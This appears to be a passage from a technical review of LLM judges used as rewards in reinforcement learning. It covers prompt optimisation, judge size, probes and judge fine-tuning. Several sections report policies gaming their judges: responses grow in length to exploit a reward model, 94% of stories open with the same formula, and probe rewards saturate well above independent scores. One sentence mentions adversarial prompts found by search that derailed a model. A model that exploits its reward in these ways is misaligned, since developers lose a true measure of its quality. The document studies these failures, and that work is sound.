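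A search that keeps only the prompts with the best average scores can get stuck on variants of one idea. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps every prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from these, favouring those that lead on more examples. On four tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 5.1 for beam search.

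Across six tasks, GEPA raised the same model's average score from 45.2 to 54.9. Training the weights with GRPO raised it to 48.9 and used about six times as many responses. The tasks involved answering questions, following instructions and solving mathematics problems. None involved judging, so the result shows only that prompts can matter a great deal for a model of this size.

Some of the gains from better prompts come from format. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on competition problems from 0.852 to 0.908. The new prompt specified how to write answers, for example as exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched now matched exactly. For a judge, the equivalent is fixing verdicts that a program can't read.

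### Prompt optimisation for judges

Few studies optimise a judge's prompt and report its agreement with people before and after. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the optimiser changed the prompt only by adding labelled examples. Average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The test set had ten samples, so the gain is equivalent to roughly one score per quality dimension moving half a point closer to the human score.

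Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested five methods more thoroughly. Their judges rated customer-service conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. One judge was GPT-5.4-nano, whose size is not public, and the other was a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. Neither counts as a small judge in this report, though the Gemma model takes about as much compute to run as one.

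Each test presented 500 conversations in order, and the optimiser revised the prompt up to six times, using human scores for the conversations seen so far. In one version, conversations with low human scores came first and the mix changed abruptly after conversation 214. The table shows the median reduction in average error over three runs, compared with the original prompt. A negative number means the optimised prompt did worse.

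| Judge | Method | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | New scoring rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GEPA, then added examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | New scoring rubric | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | New rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | Added examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

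Optimisation more than halved the error in most rows, but much of that gain disappeared when the conversations changed. The new rubrics had been about as good as anything tested, but after the change they did worse than the original prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics may have become too specialised, though they did not establish the cause.

### Leniency and ranking

A simpler explanation for such a pattern is that the optimiser made the judge give lower scores. When most conversations deserve low scores, this reduces the average error even if the judge is no better at telling them apart. If the mix shifts towards conversations that deserve high scores, the same tendency increases the error.

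The same thing can happen with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the judge scores each response by Δ, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and accepts those with Δ above zero. A developer then tells the judge to count a requirement as met only when the response shows it directly. If this lowers Δ by the same amount for every response, the judge accepts fewer responses but still ranks them all in the same order.

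The table shows how this would affect the example judge from earlier sections. It assumes that the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and that 20% of responses are correct. The AUC is for the score Δ before the cut-off.

| Prompt | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
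| Original | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Stricter | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Strictest | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

An optimiser that maximises accuracy would select the strictest prompt, for a gain of 12 points. The judge would still rank responses exactly as before, and moving the cut-off on Δ would have produced the same gain without a new prompt.

If the reward is the yes-or-no verdict, the stricter prompt raises the average advantage of correct responses over incorrect ones from 1.22 to 1.45, so the policy should learn somewhat faster if the judge's errors are random. But if the reward is Δ itself, the shift it causes in Δ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

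Real instructions don't shift every score equally, so some will improve the ranking. To check whether a new prompt does, a developer can compare it with the old one by AUC and within-prompt correlation, or choose the best cut-off for each before comparing accuracy. In *CUARewardBench*, the 7-billion-parameter judge recognised more failed runs with one prompt than with another, which could reflect a better ranking or just a stricter judge.

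### Few labels, missing knowledge and changing responses

Choosing the best of many prompts with few labels makes the winner look more accurate than it is. One method in *PromptOps* compares 13 prompts on the same batch. If all 13 are really 80% accurate and make unrelated errors, the best one will appear to be about 89% accurate on 50 labels and about 85% on 200. The final test therefore needs labels that weren't used to choose the prompt.

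Optimised prompts can also do worse than the original on new data. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.9 to 28.2. Small changes in wording can lower scores even more. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts, adding a few irrelevant facts about honey, rivers and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The model usually copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving its answer. A developer should therefore check the share of unreadable verdicts after every change to a judge's prompt.

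General instructions can't give a judge the answer to a question it can't solve. For example, Advani's checklist and turn-by-turn prompts did not enable judges to reliably recognise false claims of success. A rubric written for each question can supply the missing facts, but only if its author knows them.

During training, the responses change because the policy is learning what the judge accepts. This probably hurts a prompt's accuracy more than the change in *PromptOps*, where the conversations did not change in response to the judge. Optimising the prompt again helps if it happens soon enough. Kleinkop and colleagues measured an average error of 0.47 when they revised the scoring rubric whenever the error over the last 20 conversations was too high, compared with 0.53 when they revised it on a fixed schedule. However, their system received a human score immediately for every conversation,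 which would be impractical for most training runs.

None of these studies of automatic optimisation trained policies with both the judge's old and new prompts and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues, who compared hand-written prompts and found that the more accurate prompt did not always train the better policy. An improvement in a judge's agreement with people, such as the rise from 0.80 to 0.86, therefore can't be used to predict how much the policy will improve.

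## Whether a larger judge gives a better reward

If better prompts don't fix a small judge, the obvious next step is to use a larger one. This helps only if the larger judge is more accurate on a fixed set of responses and the added accuracy produces a better policy. Recent studies mostly find that larger judges are more accurate, but their results conflict on whether this improves the policy.

### Accuracy on fixed responses

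*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen3 judges on two benchmarks of ready-made responses. JudgeBench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. The share of pairs the judge ranked correctly rose from 34.0% with 0.6 billion parameters to 62.3% with 14 billion. Guessing would get 50%, so the smallest judges probably gave many pairs equal scores, which count as errors. On RewardBench 2, where the judge has to score the best of several responses highest, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 67.6%. A 32-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 14-billion one on either benchmark.

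Model family also affects a judge's accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) had three judges grade solutions to GSM8K school math problems with a reference solution in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge agreed with the known answers 86.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 judge and 72.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judge.

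### Doubling the judge in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the most systematic test of judge size in training. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Stories have no correct answer to check against, so the researchers built a gold evaluator to stand in for one. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold evaluator then labeled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories to train the smaller judges, and it also scored the trained policies. A larger judge could therefore do better in this study just by imitating the gold evaluator more closely.

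Each judge came in two versions. The answer-only version names the better story immediately and was trained on the labels with supervised learning. The reasoning version writes out its reasoning first and was trained with GRPO, receiving a reward for each correct verdict.

The policies learned through online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preferences instead of numerical rewards. The policy writes two new stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the software drops the pair. Otherwise, training reduces the loss

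$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where y⁺ is the story that the judge preferred and y⁻ is the other one. This makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other, compared with the reference model.

The gold evaluator compared stories from different versions of the policies, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Each rating below is the average for the five highest-rated versions from a run.

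For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the rating rose with the size of the answer-only judge, from 1,467 with 4 billion parameters to 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. It rose less steadily with the size of the reasoning judge, and was higher with 8 billion parameters (1,488) than with 14 billion (1,437).

Raychev and colleagues fitted the ratings from all 16 runs to the logarithms of the policy's size and the judge's size. Doubling the size of an answer-only judge is associated with a gain of 136 points, equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons. For a reasoning judge, the gain is 116 points, or 66%. Doubling the policy's size is associated with a gain of 176 points under answer-only judges and 119 under reasoning judges.

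These fits describe the runs used to calculate them and haven't been tested on new ones. The fit explains 95% of the variation in ratings, but it has three coefficients for every eight runs. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, the answer-only judges gained only about 90 points per doubling in size, so the gains were probably larger among the smallest judges.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

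On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in training, the answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight pairings. The table shows their lead in Elo points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Policy | Judge | Lead at the peak | Lead in the five-version average |
|---|---|---|---|
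| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

Five of the eight intervals in each column lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the sample of comparisons but not variation between training runs, because each pairing had only one run per type of judge.

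Something similar happened with different versions of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The judge was 79.2% accurate on fixed pairs after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Part of the explanation may be which pairs a judge gets wrong. Suppose Δ measures how much the policy has moved towards the story that the gold evaluator prefers. A correct label gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong label gives −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of these losses differ by

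$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{correct}}=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta .$$

The right-hand side depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions, as in the earlier example of a favoured style. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation because they didn't save the data needed to measure it.

They also suggest that the reasoning judges learned arguments that work on human stories but fail on the policy's. GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, so nothing checked the reasoning. The policies' ratings fit this explanation, falling by an average of 130 points from peak to end under reasoning judges and by 60 under answer-only judges. So do the results of Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges remained reliable only if they had first learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning.

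But the gold evaluator may favour the answer-only judges, because it is also an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by the same supervised method and may share their biases. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peak ratings. Based on those ratings, the policies with answer-only judges should have won about 60 comparisons, but they won 42, which is close to half.

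Another reason for caution is that when the policy and the answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The policy had apparently found a formula that the gold evaluator scored highly, and human readers might not like it as much. The study shows that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor way to choose a judge, but it doesn't establish that training with answer-only judges produces better writing.

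### The best policy from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge

*EVOLM* suggests the opposite about judge size. It trains one Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters as both the policy and the rubric writer, switching between the two roles every 50 steps. A separate judge, whose weights stay fixed, scores responses against the rubrics. The rubric writer's reward depends mostly on how much higher the judge scores a recent response than an older one to the same prompt. The method assumes that the recent response is better.

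The study evaluated the policies on twelve benchmarks, nearly all with checkable answers, so the scores mostly measure correctness. The last column of the table averages scores on the ten benchmarks that don't involve programming.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Policy, all twelve | Policy, without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1% | 34.0% | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| 1.7B | 46.0% | 43.4% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
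| 4B | 61.6% | 55.1% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| 8B | 59.5% | 58.0% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| 14B | 67.6% | 62.3% | 69.0% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 66.5% | 61.4% | 67.7% | 67.9% |

Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best policy overall, although that judge was far less accurate than the larger ones on fixed responses. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the rubrics matters more than the judge's ability.

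The 1.7-billion-parameter judge leads only because of the two programming benchmarks. Without them, the 32-billion-parameter judge is slightly ahead, and only 1.2 points separate the best policy from the worst. On HumanEval+, one of the two, policy scores ranged from 72% to 86% across judges, but they also ranged from 72% to 89% when Li and colleagues kept the 1.7-billion-parameter judge and changed only the rubric-writing prompt and the rubric writer's reward. The table is therefore better evidence that judge size made little difference than that the smaller judge was best.

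Changing the judge also changed the rubrics, because the rubric writer learns from the judge's scores. Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges can work with vague criteria, so training with them does less to make the writer precise. Their other results support this. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2 with rubrics from a writer trained alongside the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, but only 59.5% with rubrics from a writer trained alongside the 8-billion-parameter judge itself. A developer might therefore do best to train the rubric writer with a small judge and then use a larger one for the rewards, though nobody has tested this combination.

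The gap between accuracy and usefulness was even wider for Skywork-RM-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above every judge in the table, but the policy trained with it was the worst in the study, at 59.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also had trouble with Skywork-RM-V2 in *QUBRIC*, the Amazon method for writing prompts and rubrics together. They report that responses grew rapidly during training and exceeded the benchmarks' length limits. The policy's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty, the score was 71.4. A preference for long answers may barely reduce a reward model's accuracy on fixed responses of ordinary length, but a policy can exploit that preference by writing longer and longer responses.

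### From 32 to 235 billion parameters, and from 8 to 128 billion

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same 32-billion-parameter policy with three different judges, keeping the prompts and rubrics fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold evaluator for all scores in this table. PLawBench tests legal reasoning.

| Judge during training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
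|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter judge did as well as the one seven times its size. Using the gold evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge gave no advantage either. One reason may be that it rewarded longer responses during training, so more of the policy's answers reached the length limit in the final test.

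The judge's size mattered more in *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026), where the policy was a small network rather than a language model. The network learned from scratch to move through a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. After each walk through the graph, a judge read the collected facts and decided whether they supported a given statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The reward was 1 if they did, 0.5 if they were only relevant, and 0 otherwise.

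To test the trained network, Mikhaylov and colleagues passed the facts it collected to a language model, which used them to answer 150 questions. Another model compared these answers with reference answers. With a 24-billion-parameter judge, the system scored 0.697, compared with 0.673 for a conventional search of the graph. This difference is within the margin of error for 150 questions, so the advantage is uncertain. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the system scored below the conventional search. The researchers describe the drop with this smallest judge as substantial. With a 128-billion-parameter judge, the system scored only slightly higher than with the 24-billion-parameter one.

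### Why the studies disagree

Rubrics are probably part of the reason. Size helped in the creative-writing study, where the judge had to choose the better story without written criteria, and in *RANGER*, where it had to work out what a set of facts implied. Size made little difference in *QUBRIC* and *EVOLM*, where the rubrics often contained the answer. For an *EVOLM* question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the criterion with 80% of the weight stated that the answer was 144, so a judge could check a response against it without solving the problem.

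Gunjal and colleagues' earlier results fit the same pattern, because the policy's score rose steadily with judge size only when the judge had no rubric.

Even with rubrics, small judges are less accurate than large ones. In *EVOLM*, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 13.5 points higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter one on RewardBench 2 when the rubrics came from an untrained writer, and 16.4 points higher when they came from a trained writer. But the larger judge's extra accuracy no longer seemed to help the policy.

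The evidence is weak that larger judges also give nearly every good response the maximum score, which would leave the policy little to learn from. Xie and colleagues saw rewards near the maximum from a classifier on an 8-billion-parameter judge. In *RANGER*, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge gave the highest rewards and the 128-billion-parameter judge gave the lowest. Zhang and colleagues found slightly fewer groups with all criteria passed or all failed under their 235-billion-parameter judge.

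The evaluations also differ. In the creative-writing study, the gold evaluator supplied the labels for training the judges, so a judge that imitates this evaluator better has a built-in advantage. *EVOLM* doesn't have this bias, but some of its benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Every policy in the comparison of judge sizes scored between 95.7% and 95.9% on GSM8K, so that benchmark can't show which judge was better.

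Both studies also rely on single training runs, which is a bigger problem for *EVOLM* than for the creative-writing study. Changing how often the policy and rubric writer took turns moved the *EVOLM* average between 67.9% and 69.3%, so differences of about a point between judges mean little. Li and colleagues also used the 1.7-billion-parameter judge in their main experiments, and some of the other settings may suit it best. In the creative-writing study, the fitted gain from the smallest to the largest answer-only judge is about 600 points, so repeated runs would probably not erase it.

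The studies also cover different judge sizes. The smallest judge in *QUBRIC* is larger than the middle one in *RANGER*, so both findings could be right if the benefit of a larger judge levels off somewhere above 20 billion parameters. *QUBRIC* is little help to a developer whose judge has 8 billion parameters or fewer. The creative-writing study and *RANGER* suggest moving to a larger judge when the task has no rubric and the judge must supply the knowledge. If detailed rubrics already contain that knowledge, *EVOLM* suggests that the money may be better spent elsewhere.

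### Large judges and small policies

A judge much larger than the policy can work very well on mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on competition problems using a judge with about 27 billion parameters that never saw the correct answers. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge.

The judge reads a solution and returns a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. It answers with the options in both orders, and the software averages the two probabilities to cancel any preference for a position. A formula with two constants then adjusts the result:

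$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right).$$

Here p is the averaged probability and r is the reward. The researchers chose a and b using 1,024 labeled solutions from other models, so that about 80% of solutions with a reward of 0.8 would be correct. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the update is small when the judge is equally unsure about all eight solutions to a problem.

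After 100 steps, accuracy had risen from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems with known answers. Training with the correct answers as the reward gave 76.9%, and random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. Training with the judge therefore worked about as well as training with the answer key, within a margin of roughly 1.7 points.

The judge was less reliable on hard problems. On the 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, it gave the policy's solutions an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. When the policy trained on only these problems, its MATH500 accuracy reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

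In this experiment, the judge seems to have helped by recognising correct answers, which is supervision rather than ordinary distillation. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large model's text or token probabilities. Here the policy learns from its own solutions and receives only one number per solution from the judge. The answer key, which contains no reasoning, produced the same gain.

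Shen and colleagues do call their method distillation, and the case that the judge teaches the policy is somewhat stronger there. Their judge reads the policy's full reasoning. The reward is computed from the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and rewards below a threshold are set to zero. Combining this reward with rewards based on known answers raised the mathematics scores of policies with fewer than 1 billion parameters by 5 to 10 points, compared with using known answers alone. The gain for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy was about 1.5 points.

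Much of this gain could come from training on more problems. GSM8K has about 7,400 training problems with known answers, while the unlabeled collection that the judge could grade has about 385,000. A judge that only recognised correct answers would still make the unlabeled problems usable for training.

Two results suggest that the judge's rewards might contain more information than whether an answer is right. They improved performance on related tasks, and with enough unlabeled problems they worked better than rewards based on model-supplied answers. But model-supplied answers can be wrong, so that comparison is inconclusive. A clearer test would train two policies on the same problems, one rewarded with the judge's scores and the other using verified answers. If the policy trained with the judge did better, the judge's scores would have to contain useful information about the reasoning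 beyond whether the answer was right.

Neither mathematics study trained the same policy with judges of several sizes from one family, so neither shows how large the judge has to be. Shen and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, which agreed with the known answers on 88% of GSM8K solutions when they read its verdict from the "Yes" and "No" probabilities. This judge is small in absolute terms but more than eight times the size of their smallest policies.

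## Training a small judge and sending hard cases to a larger one

A developer can train the small judge instead of rewording its prompt or replacing it. The method that takes the least compute leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a probe, the linear classifier on activations described in the first section. Xie and colleagues compared probes with the other two readouts on fixed responses, then used probes as rewards.

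### What a probe recovers from a small judge

The science test has 1,500 questions, each with two responses, the dataset's reference answer and one from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-4o labeled every criterion as met or not met, so the scores below measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels.

The measure is macro-F1. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" verdicts, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones, then

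$$F_{\text{yes}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},\qquad F_{\text{no}}=\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The example judge from earlier sections has an F_yes of 0.58 and an F_no of 0.81, so its macro-F1 is 0.70. A judge that rejects everything is 80% accurate on the same responses, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because its F_yes is zero.

| Qwen3 judge | Written verdict | Token probabilities | Probe |
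|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts barely distinguished met criteria from unmet ones. Based on the published error shares, the judge accepted roughly 90% of the criteria that GPT-4o marked as met and 89% of those that GPT-4o marked as unmet. For example, one criterion required an explanation that fusion in stars releases energy by converting mass. The response said only that stars turn hydrogen into helium, but the judge still wrote "yes", while the probe marked the criterion as unmet. Overall, the probe recognised about 85% of the met criteria and 82% of the unmet ones.

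To train the probe, Xie and colleagues rescaled the frozen judge's last-token activation vector h and fitted the weights w and b in

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

so that p was high when GPT-4o had said yes and low when it had said no. They repeated this for different layers, and picked the layer and the cut-off on p that worked best on 200 separate questions. Labels for 100 training questions were enough for a macro-F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.834 for 1,000.

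The judge's weights never changed, so the probe was using information about the criteria that was already in the judge's activations but missing from its written verdict.

However, part of the gap between 0.449 and 0.835 probably comes from the choice of cut-offs. Xie and colleagues chose the probe's cut-off using labeled data but left the cut-off for token probabilities at zero. A judge that strongly favors "yes" will do badly with that cut-off even if it ranks responses well.

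The probe may also have relied partly on superficial features. A probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 0.738. Half of the test responses were reference answers, which probably met more criteria than the model's answers and may have differed in style. A probe could pick up such a difference without detecting whether a response met the criterion.

The results on other models' responses fit this suspicion. Xie and colleagues added answers from two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and OLMo 2, and retested the same probe. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.741, still well above the written verdict's 0.394. Half of this larger test was still the original responses, so the drop on the new ones was steeper. Agreement with GPT-4o was 84% on the original half and works out to about 65% on the added half.

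### Policies trained with probes

For the training runs, Xie and colleagues fitted new probes on only 500 responses, which cost about $2.43 to label. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge, and GPT-4o scored the results on 100 held-out questions.

| Judge during training | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
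| 1.7B, probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every judge produced a large improvement over the untrained policy. The ranking among the judges is much less certain, because the intervals mostly overlap and the study lists only one random seed. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe may be no better as a reward than the 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdict. Its lead over the 8-billion-parameter probe is more convincing, even though the larger probe was more accurate on fixed responses. The larger probe's rewards had saturated near the maximum.

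The average rewards at the end of training also suggest that the policies learned to exploit the probes. In a sample of 32 responses per judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe gave an average reward of 0.91, and the 8-billion-parameter probe gave 1.00. GPT-4o scored the policies trained with these probes at 0.64 and 0.51. The gap was much smaller with the written verdict, where the average reward was 0.71 and the GPT-4o score was 0.59. The rewards and the GPT-4o scores come from different questions, so the gaps are only approximate.

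Speed is the clearer advantage. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe spent 2.33 hours judging, while the 8-billion-parameter judge took 10.7 times as long, 24.98 hours, to write its verdicts. The two judges differ in both size and whether they write verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show how much time each difference saves. Total run time fell by less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran partly in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time.

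GPT-4o supplied both the probes' labels and the final scores. As one check on this, GPT-5 regraded 99 responses, and its grades matched GPT-4o's with a macro-F1 of 0.853. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe scored nearly as high on fixed responses, at 0.835, so a probe that agreed with GPT-4o much more closely might just be reproducing GPT-4o's particular way of grading.

In the other check, members of the research team did a blind comparison of the untrained policy and the one trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. They preferred the trained policy on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6. This confirms that training helped, but nobody compared the trained policies with each other, so the result doesn't support the claim that the probe beats the larger judge.

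The same policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which has checkable answers, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a gain of that size could be due to chance.

### Fine-tuning the judge's weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge itself to reproduce known verdicts, sometimes together with written reasoning. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it raised the macro-F1 of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts on science questions from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe. On PointRubric, their second test, where every rubric has six criteria in a standard format, it raised weighted accuracy from 0.518 to 0.902, slightly above the probe's 0.875. But it lowered the weighted accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts on PointRubric from 0.888 to 0.846.

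With reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and gets a reward based on the verdict. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way. The judge scores two responses from 1 to 10. Its own reward has four parts:

- 1 point for the correct format, with deductions for errors.
- 2 points for putting the responses in the right order, or −1.5 for the wrong order.
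- 1 point if both scores match the labels exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the scores are off by at most 2 points in total.
- 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as in the labels.

Suppose the labels are 8 and 5:

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
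| 9 and 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 and 8 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The second and third answers are equally far from the labels, but the one that exaggerates the difference gets a higher reward. Rewarding exaggeration does little harm if only the order matters, but it's a problem if a developer wants to use the judge's confidence.

On PandaLM, a benchmark with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 64.0% of pairs before training, 73.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.3% after reinforcement learning. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.5%, 70.6% and 77.7%. Reinforcement learning's lead over supervised fine-tuning was much smaller on test pairs labeled by GPT-4, which had also labeled the training data. On those pairs, the lead was 1.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for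 the 3-billion-parameter model.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Think-J*. They first fine-tuned the judge on 707 difficult comparisons with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, and then trained it with GRPO on about 9,800 examples. The GRPO reward was 1 for the correct preference, minus up to 0.5 for a badly formatted answer. It also included a term that depended on how strongly the judge preferred one response, on a scale from 1 to 3.

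On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 77.4% to 85.3% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 68.8% to 84.1%. The 707 examples alone brought them to 80.0% and 76.5%. The term for strength of preference helped a 32-billion-parameter judge slightly but made the 7-billion-parameter one worse. Huang and colleagues used a scale with only three levels because the model's scores tended towards the extremes.

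A simpler method, a scalar reward model built from the same Llama model and trained on the same preferences, scored 83.9%, 0.2 points below *Think-J*. The scalar version built from the Qwen model scored only 77.3%.

Both *JudgeLRM* and *Think-J* measured agreement on fixed pairs and didn't test their judges as rewards for a policy.

### Trained judges as rewards

Whitehouse and colleagues ran that test in *RLLM*, using J1, an earlier recipe from the same group. They sampled 16 responses to each mathematics problem from the policy, and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS labeled each response as correct or incorrect. After balancing the two classes, they had 18,774 examples. They trained the judge on these with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

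The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column shows its average accuracy on five mathematics competitions with known answers. None of the judges saw a reference answer.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | – | 35.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B, prompt only | 56.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B, J1 training | 56.9% | 37.8% |
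| Qwen3, 32B, prompt only | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, 32B, J1 training | 81.1% | 43.4% |

J1 training made the 32-billion-parameter judge much more accurate but barely changed the small judge's accuracy. The accuracy test had only 100 responses, so it could have missed a gain of a few points. Still, the small judge produced no better a policy after training than it did with prompting alone.

Even for the large judge, the benefit to the policy is uncertain. Nearly all of the 1.5-point gain comes from one competition, HMMT 2024, and without it the gain is about 0.3 points. An 11-point rise in the judge's accuracy may therefore have barely improved the policy's mathematics, although the policy's accuracy on a set of physics problems rose from 16.5% to 18.8%.

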